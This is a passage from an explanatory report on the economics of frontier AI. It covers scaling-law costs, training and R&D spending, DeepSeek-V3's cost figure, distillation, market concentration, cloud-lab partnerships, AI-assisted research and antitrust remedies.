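and it again favours about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the chart's data independently and agreed that size and data should grow equally, but found the uncertainty about the exponent a to be more than forty times what the original paper had reported.

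Many developers now deliberately depart from the best split between model size and training text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that they take less compute to run. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 2.6 times the text. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would exceed the extra compute spent on training.

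### What each improvement costs

The exponent γ determines how much compute an improvement takes. To cut the reducible loss to a fraction f of its present value, a developer needs (1/f)^(1/γ) times as much compute.

| Exponent | Origin | Compute for a 10% cut in reducible loss | Compute for a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | Small transformers trained by Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 times | 1,700 times |
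| 0.154 | Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula | 2.0 times | 90 times |
| 0.178 | Besiroglu and colleagues' correction | 1.8 times | 49 times |

Suppose a training run costs $10 million and the exponent is 0.154. If compute prices stayed the same, halving the reducible loss would cost about $900 million, and halving it again would cost about $81 billion.

The exponents were measured on different texts, split into tokens in different ways, so part of the spread doesn't come from the models. Even forecasts based on a single set of experiments are very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, reanalysed four published sets of training runs and looked for formulas that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's formula. They then compared the formulas' forecasts for training runs up to 300 times larger than any in the data. Under the most pessimistic formula,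 reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic one, depending on the set.

Some of that spread arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit. In an artificial example, however, two formulas both within 1% of the best fit differed 75-fold. A developer can therefore be confident that more compute will help and still badly misjudge how much a particular result will cost.

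### Why a small change in loss can be worth paying for

The gains look small when measured by total loss. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for an equally well-balanced model trained with ten times the compute.

But many tokens are easy for both models, so the improvement is probably concentrated in the difficult ones. If all of it fell on one token in fifty, the model's probability for the correct token in those cases could rise from 5% to 70%. The older comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is consistent with this. The formula gives Gopher a loss only about 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, yet their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points.

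Small differences in accuracy per step matter more on long tasks. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.5% of the time does so in 61%. Customers who have to check and repair the work may value that difference highly, but no scaling law predicts how much more useful a model becomes as its loss falls.

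### From compute to money

The cost of renting chips for a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price:

cost = C/(peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second takes about 80 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $160 million. At 20% utilisation, it would cost $280 million.

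Buying the chips costs far more than using them for one training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that OpenAI used $800 million of hardware to train GPT-4, but that the final run cost only $40 million. The $40 million covers energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, since OpenAI could use the hardware for other work afterwards. A newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them, but estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those based on energy and lost hardware value.

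Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64%, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. However, the data centres that use this energy are expensive to build. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a page of research summaries, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

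Developers also pay for failed runs, experiments and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind released models. The last column multiplies their figures.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
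|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are uncertain. One video model accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and without it MiniMax's share would be close to OpenAI's. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but they counted only work towards that model, whereas the newer figures cover all the computing a company's researchers did.

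### The latest estimates

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. More recent estimates suggest slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost of a run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about twofold a year. The slower growth may partly reflect missing data, because the figures cover only some models.

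Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute or cost for the closed flagship models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Companies' financial accounts give a better idea of current spending, but not of spending on any one model.

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) used them to separate Anthropic's spending on building models from its spending on running them. People often confuse these two costs with the cost of matching an existing model.

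| Cost | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the frontier | Experiments, staff and ever larger runs | Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 |
| Matching last year's frontier | The same, minus what better methods, cheaper chips and others' discoveries save | MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year |
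| Serving users | The number of users and the length of their requests and answers | Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 |

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in that half-year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. In all of 2025 it spent $7.33 billion, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

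These bills depend on larger investments by the companies that own the data centres. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year. That sum also pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. In May, Epoch AI wrote that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. These totals indicate how much capacity the industry is building, not the cost of a frontier model, because many other businesses use the same data centres.

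### How fast it gets cheaper to catch up

Last year's best model costs less to reproduce this year because developers have better methods and cheaper chips. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the price of a given amount of computation falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year. There is much less agreement about how quickly methods improve.

Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months means a 2.8-fold saving in compute per year. Gundlach and colleagues find a 2.1-fold yearly saving when they use the LSTM as the baseline. When they use a transformer instead, they find only a one-off twofold gain for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, and no yearly progress. They also cite Whitfill, who argued in 2025 that biases in the historical data could have inflated Ho and colleagues' total by about a factor of ten.

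This is what each view implies for a model that cost $100 million to train a year ago, including the cheaper chips:

| Yearly saving from better methods | Cost after one year |
|---|---|
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months, the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range) | $14 million |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | $26 million |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, measured against LSTMs) | $35 million |
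| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | $40 million |
| None | $72 million |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues studied innovations only up to 2023 and ran no experiments on data selection, where a newer dataset may have brought large gains. But a company that starts with a good transformer can't count on repeating the savings that came from abandoning the LSTM.

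The prices users pay can fall faster than training costs because competition, smaller models and better serving software also lower prices. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. More recently, Anthropic reported a smaller drop, saying that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. Axios notes that demand has grown faster than prices have fallen, so cheaper use hasn't reduced the industry's total spending.

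### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

The best-known figure for cheap training is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 in its December 2024 technical report. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

The number is plausible for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, in which the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their standard peak speed. That implies a utilisation of 35%, which is good but not extraordinary. (V3 used a low-precision number format with a higher peak speed, so its utilisation measured against that peak would be lower.)

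DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff costs and the purchase of the cluster's 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. If the final run accounted for the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek's total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek hasn't published the actual share.

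The $5.6 million covers only V3's final run, so GPT-4's final run, at $40 million, is a fairer comparison than the billions that many people cited for American companies' total spending. V3 was still much cheaper, but it came 21 months after GPT-4 and performed roughly as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3. DeepSeek had shown that a skilled team could match a recent frontier model at low cost, but the $5.6 million tells us little about the cost of being the first to reach that level.

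### How distillation helps followers

A follower can also learn from a finished model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If the follower has the teacher's weights, it can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If it can only use the teacher through a paid service, it usually gets only the text of the answers.

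Training on a stronger model's answers saves a follower much of the search for good solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared this method with reinforcement learning, using an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. After extensive reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 72.6%.

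Collecting the answers can be cheap. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If we assume, for illustration, that each answer had 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the answers would have cost about $390,000, less than 0.3% of MiniMax's $141 million for research compute.

Distillation needs a capable student and an existing teacher, so it is more useful for catching up with the frontier than for advancing it. Its contribution is also hard to measure. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because they can skip experiments. MiniMax fitted this pattern, but Z.ai did not.

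### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The loss formula covers only pre-training. Developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and then learns from them. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, but chips are usually less efficient at generation. If utilisation during generation is a quarter of that during training, generation takes more than half the total chip time.

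Reinforcement learning once added little to the cost of training. DeepSeek put its cost for R1 at $294,000, not counting the base model. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. At that scale, reinforcement learning could double the cost of the final training run.

Developers can also spend more compute on each answer by letting the model reason at length before it replies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute, though it made the models substantially more expensive to use. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer generates 21 times as many tokens as one that answers directly.

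This shifts part of the cost from training to use. A small company pays for long answers only when customers request them, which is easier than paying for a huge training run in advance. But larger rivals can also use long answers, with a better base model.

### Whether high costs keep rivals out

Scaling laws make a lead expensive but small. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would have a reducible loss only 24% higher if the scaling exponent is 0.093, or 51% higher if it is 0.178. The leader's spending will shut others out only if more compute keeps bringing useful improvements and enough buyers pay extra for the best model.

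Continued improvement isn't guaranteed. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends ending but noted that they must flatten out eventually. Larger models also need more text. Under the corrected formula, training with 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 50 trillion tokens, assuming that text quality stays constant as the dataset grows. If returns to scale ran out, followers could catch up because further spending would do little to improve the leaders' models.

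Whether buyers pay for the best model depends on what the work is worth. Suppose the leading model costs $5 per attempt and completes 80% of a customer's tasks, while a cheaper one costs $0.50 and completes 70%. For a task worth $100, the average net gain is $75 with the leading model and $69.50 with the cheaper one. For a task worth $10, it is $3 with the leading model and $6.50 with the cheaper one. The leading model is the better choice only for tasks worth more than $45.

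Revenue figures offer some evidence that quality matters. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but rose only 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to their rivals. He also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the effect of quality alone is unclear. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, but politics and access to customers also affect that figure.

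Customers also help a company pay for its next model. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, Anthropic needed about $9 billion in revenue to cover its $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, and its revenue was $16.3 billion. It made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

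A newcomer with no customers would need investors to cover the whole amount. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. But Anthropic already had a successful product, and its suppliers require firm commitments. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity.

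## Why few companies build frontier models and whether that can last

High costs explain why most companies never try to build a frontier model, but they don't explain why about five do, rather than one or fifty, or show whether those five can keep everyone else out.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input to it. A monopoly has one seller, and an oligopoly has a few, each big enough to affect the others' prices. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. A market is contestable if outsiders can enter quickly and leave without losing most of their investment. The threat of entry can then hold prices down even if there is only one seller.

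Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five firms with 20% each give 2,000, while one firm with 60% and four with 10% each give 4,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, so even a market split equally among five rivals would qualify. But market shares don't show whether anyone could displace the leaders. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) therefore proposes a dashboard that also covers entry, innovation, changes in rank, switching and access to important inputs.

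### The argument from fixed costs

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave the main economic argument for expecting few developers. A developer pays a large fixed cost for compute, data and staff before it sells anything, but each answer then costs little to produce. If F is the fixed cost, v the cost of serving one unit and Q the number of units sold, the average cost is

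average cost = F/Q + v

It falls as sales grow, because the developer spreads the same research over more customers.

Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 allows a rough calculation, assuming that the $5.93 billion Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use is a fixed cost and that the $2.38 billion for serving customers grows in proportion to sales. One unit is everything Anthropic sold in those six months.

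| Sales | Fixed cost | Serving cost | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | $5.93 billion | $0.24 billion | $61.7 billion |
| 0.5 units | $5.93 billion | $1.19 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 1 unit | $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2 units | $5.93 billion | $4.76 billion | $5.3 billion |

A rival that did the same research for a tenth of the customers would have to charge each of them more than seven times as much to cover its compute. Two companies that each did this research and split Anthropic's customers would spend $14.2 billion in total, compared with $8.3 billion for one company. In this simple form, the market is a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek accept this implication and note that a single producer would avoid duplicated training costs but would also gain great power over its customers.

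Vipra and Korinek list other forces that favour size. One model can plan holidays and check code, so a company that sells both services needs only one expensive training run. Early entrants have already secured staff, data and chips that latecomers must compete for. They expected few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where engineers and computing power are easier to find.

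### Why several developers survive

Several firms can survive in a natural monopoly if each earns enough to pay its fixed cost. Let S be total sales in the market and m the share of revenue that a firm keeps after serving costs. The market then has room for at most

n = mS/F

equal firms. With sales of $100 billion a year, a margin of 60% and research costs of $10 billion per firm, that makes six. If a price war cuts the margin to 30%, only three can survive.

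A growing market makes room for more firms only if research costs grow more slowly than sales. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that research costs often grow at least as fast. When spending more makes a product better and buyers reward quality, rivals raise their research budgets as the market expands. If sales and research costs both double, the market in the example still has room for only six firms. Scaling laws give AI developers a strong reason to raise their budgets in this way.

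Limited capacity has also protected weaker companies. The average-cost argument holds only if the cheapest producer can expand at will. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it couldn't have served all its rivals' customers even if they had wanted to switch.

Some developers may be surviving mainly on investors' money. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that leading companies offered discounts of up to 75% in 2026. It interprets the price war as a bet that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits, as Google did in internet search. If that is right, the market now has more developers than it can support. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, the later version of their paper, describe fierce competition among the leaders but also economies of scale and scope that may increase concentration.

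### Chips, clouds, models and applications

"The AI market" covers at least four layers, and they differ in how concentrated they are.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Sign of how concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD | Even Anthropic, which uses all four companies' chips, depends on a handful of designers |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Anthropic earns 48% of its revenue through these three |
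| Frontier models | About five developers | The lead changes often |
| Applications | Thousands of companies | Nearly 40,000 AI start-ups |

These signs suggest that concentration is highest among suppliers of chips and computing power, though they aren't comparable market shares. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, its proprietary software for programming its chips, because code written for CUDA needs changes before it runs on a competitor's hardware. The number of start-ups comes from Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026), which predicts that larger companies will buy many of them.

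Some companies also operate in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and sells applications, so a rival in one layer may be its customer in another.

The number of frontier developers depends on how far a company can trail the best model and still count. Under a strict criterion, a company must train its own general-purpose models and offer one nearly as capable as the best available. Persuasion lists six leading developers with similar models: Alphabet (Google), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft is a doubtful case because it relied mainly on OpenAI's models for years, and excluding it leaves five companies, all American.

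A looser criterion, which allows a lag of about four months, adds the makers of the best open-weight models, including China's Moonshot. Europe contributes little under either criterion. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* calls France's Mistral the only European company anywhere near the frontier. The total can vary greatly with the definition. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article about Korinek and Vipra's research, counted at least 14 companies in the frontier market in October 2024.

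### Ties between cloud companies and laboratories

Two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as independent laboratories and raised much of their money from cloud companies. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 2026). The cloud companies bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. They also supply computing power and sell AI models of their own. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour those models and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

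Amazon holds about 9% of Anthropic in non-voting shares. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has no board seat and can't own more than 12%. Amazon therefore has little formal control, but a company can also influence another by supplying its computers and handling its sales.

Some of the money that cloud companies invest in laboratories returns to them as revenue. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue, although no outside customer has bought anything. If new investors later value the laboratory more highly, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake. Sharma (2026) says in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026,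 and that Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains.

For Anthropic, the circle explains less than it used to. In the first half of 2025, the company spent twice its revenue on compute, so investors covered much of the bill. A year later, its revenue was 1.8 times its compute spending. Outside customers could now pay for that compute, but not yet for all the capacity on order.

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity or rights to revenue, and the laboratories had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make computing power and engineers harder for others to get, make it costlier for laboratories to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive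 information that rivals lack. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Sharma goes further and argues that the deals bind laboratories to the companies they might otherwise displace. But without cloud investment, some of these laboratories might have run out of money, which would have left fewer rivals.

### How often the lead changes

Frequent changes of lead are the best evidence that no developer has secured its position. Epoch AI counted 17 between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. This makes it unlikely that the market has already tipped towards one winner. It could still be a stable oligopoly, because three companies could produce 17 changes by overtaking one another in turn.

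New entrants have also reached the frontier quickly. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of the 2024 working paper, mentions one that took 17 months, and also mentions prices close to cost. Money and access to chips still mattered, so these cases don't show that good ideas are enough to enter the market.

The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This short gap limits what the leaders can charge, because a customer who can wait four months gets similar quality from a model that any hosting company may run. The leaders can still keep their position if they continue to release better models.

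Many customers accept the delay. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models processed more than a third of the tokens, up from 23% a year earlier. The companies expected that share to reach 41% within another year. Open-weight models probably account for a smaller share of spending, since their tokens are cheaper.

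In August 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Asked whether four or five major laboratories were enough, he declined to name a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He worried more about chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers.

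His evidence for falling costs applies better to companies that are catching up than to the leaders, whose research budgets are still growing. Frequent releases don't prove that entry is easy. But his concern about suppliers matches how market power is distributed across the layers.

### Switching costs and data from use

A temporary lead could become permanent if customers found it too expensive to leave. A business that builds on one model writes instructions for it, tests it for mistakes and connects it to other software, and may have to repeat some of this work for a new one. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model and a rival offers the same quality for 20% less. The company would recover a moving cost of $50,000 in three months, but recovering $500,000 would take two and a half years, and both models will be out of date by then.

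In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought it was unclear how easily businesses could change providers. Under their contracts, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for computing power, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Microsoft and Meta, both major customers, have replaced some of their internal use of Claude with their own models to save money. Few other companies could use their own models, but many could switch to a cheaper supplier.

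Cloud companies make switching between models easier by offering several through one account. A business that buys Claude through Amazon can try another model there without changing its billing. It may find leaving Amazon much harder, because its data and other software are there too. Lock-in to a model developer is therefore probably weaker than lock-in to a cloud.

Data from users could also entrench a leader. More users produce more examples of good and bad answers, which help improve the model and attract more users. Suppose each percentage point of lead in market share this year produces g points of lead next year. If g is 0.5, a 10-point lead shrinks to 5 points and then 2.5. If g is 1.2, it grows to 12 points and then 14.4, and the leader eventually dominates the market.

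*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a more elaborate model with the same kind of threshold. Its key ratio is how strongly usage data improves an AI model relative to how quickly that data loses value. Above a certain ratio, the market tends towards natural monopoly. The paper argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback and synthetic data have pushed the industry across this threshold, and it proposes a tax on data or compulsory sharing to prevent monopoly.

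The record since 2023 gives reason to doubt that feedback from user data is strong enough to tip the market toward one developer. That year Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader, and OpenAI said it might use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. With such strong feedback, OpenAI should have pulled away, but the lead kept changing. User data may matter more as models learn from long tasks at work, where one developer could collect examples that others can't find online.

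### Compute contracts and acquisitions

Long contracts for computing power can keep rivals out when chips are scarce. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, according to its amended filing. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, but it owes the minimum even if it leaves some of that capacity unused. For example, if it used only $90 billion of its $110 billion Amazon commitment by April 2036, it would still owe the other $20 billion.

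Such a contract secures capacity that a competitor can't then buy, but it becomes a burden if demand falls short. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is available, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Published totals differ in what they include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) contrasts Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it unavoidable, with MarketWatch's $807 billion, which includes spending that may never happen.

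Leaders can also buy companies that might have challenged them. In many recent deals, the larger company has instead licensed a start-up's technology and hired its key staff, which can avoid a merger review. Mint's article lists Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection in 2024, Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip designer Groq in December 2025.

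Vipra and Korinek's 2023 paper listed five leading laboratories with investments from big technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Hugging Face and Cohere. Microsoft, an investor in Inflection, hired its chief executive as part of the 2024 deal. Nvidia, an investor in Hugging Face, agreed in 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Within about three years, early investors had thus taken over, or agreed to take over, two of the five. The sample is tiny, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, but acquisitions can evidently remove independent companies faster than changes in which company leads would suggest.

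### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A company whose models help it build better ones could keep extending its lead. Vipra and Korinek thought that even slow self-improvement would change the market by making technical progress rapid and sustained. Only incumbents that invested still more in research, production and marketing at once would then gain lasting advantages.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

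The share of work that an AI leads differs from the increase in research speed. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of working time and now took none, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and scarce computing power delays experiments. It could also be larger if Claude speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead.

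Whether AI-accelerated research extends a developer's lead depends on the AI its rivals use. If the leader works 35% faster and a follower with slightly older AI works 20% faster, then in a year the leader does research that would have taken 16.2 months at the old pace, and the follower does 14.4 months' worth. The gap grows by 1.8 months, unless the follower closes it by copying. Anthropic also sells its models, so rivals may be able to use much of the same help. A developer would extend its lead more by keeping its best research model to itself for a long time, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

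AI-assisted research could plausibly widen a lead by months, but the measurements published so far don't show that it has made any lead permanent. It is still the mechanism most likely to end the pattern of frequent lead changes, because Claude's share of the work rose so quickly.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the future of the market, based on two open questions about how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

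| | Cheap to build | Expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI: many developers catch up, and the profits move to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell nearly identical models, and the profits move to infrastructure |
| Distinct models | Specialized Frontiers: many leaders, each with its own data and field | Big AI: a few companies stay ahead and earn oligopoly profits |

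Gahntz finds that the high valuations of frontier laboratories are justified in only one of four scenarios, Big AI, while suppliers of chips and computing power benefit in all four. Application developers do best when models are cheap and interchangeable.

The evidence from 2026 best fits Brent Crude AI at the frontier, where models are expensive to build but similar enough that developers discount heavily. Open-weight models, a few months behind the frontier, make that part of the market look more like Generic AI. Self-accelerating research would push the market towards Big AI, as would usage data if it tipped the market.

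### What a bust would do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a fall in investment could strengthen the largest companies. Wheeler compares AI with the railroads and says that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an article from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes how control of American railroads became much more concentrated after a financial panic in 1873. In the early 1900s, seven groups of financiers controlled two thirds of the network.

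AI companies could follow the same path. A laboratory that owes fixed sums for computing power gets into financial trouble when sales fall short, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft can draw on profits from their other businesses. Those three could then acquire the laboratory's staff and technology cheaply.

The AI boom could end in a bust. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, saw a danger of "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) describes a week in late 2026 in which the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion. By 26 November, Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen below their initial price, according to *Off the Rails* (2026) in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily.

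The comparison with railroads is limited because a developer's customers can switch to a model hosted elsewhere, while a railroad that owned the only line into a town kept its customers after a crash. An AI crash would also hurt the cloud companies, which have invested billions in the laboratories and in data centres to serve them. Open-weight models would remain available if their developers went bankrupt, and CITP suggests that research on them could support new work after a crash. Wheeler's warning is therefore more convincing for independent laboratories than for AI models in general.

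### Remedies

Merger control could stop leading companies from buying potential rivals, but the usual tests can miss such deals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the European Union normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover there. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face falls below that threshold because Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million worldwide. European regulators are nonetheless examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware, and the US Department of Justice is making inquiries about the purchase. Licensing deals escape the tests even more easily. Regulators could judge a deal by its price or by what the buyer gains, though reviewing every small purchase could deter people from founding start-ups they hope to sell.

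Others want to undo existing ties. Sharma would make companies give up their stakes in one another. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Separation would reduce cloud companies' incentive to favour a laboratory they partly own. It would also remove a major source of money for laboratories, so it is riskier for a newcomer than for a company like Anthropic, which can now sell shares to the public.

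Interoperability rules would let customers move their data and software between suppliers more easily. Gahntz considers them useful in nearly every scenario, along with lower costs for switching cloud providers and public purchasing that supports alternatives. Interoperability rules apply to the layer where lock-in seems strongest, but they wouldn't help a newcomer pay for a frontier training run.

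Public computing power might allow more developers to build frontier models, if governments provided enough of it. Building new data centres would be expensive, but *After the AI Crash* suggests that the US Congress turn data centres abandoned after a bust into a public cloud. This cloud could support university research and safety testing even if its chips were too old for frontier models. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) warn in *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like* that European subsidies may deepen dependence on American companies. Mistral develops its models in partnership with Nvidia, and the German translation company DeepL works with Amazon's cloud, so part of the money spent on European AI goes to American suppliers.

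In case few developers remain, Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to entry while regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. Such rules protect customers when competition can't, but large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. If regulators imposed these rules while the lead still changed every few weeks, they might protect the incumbents. Competition law can also restrict safety agreements between developers, so those agreements need separate rules.

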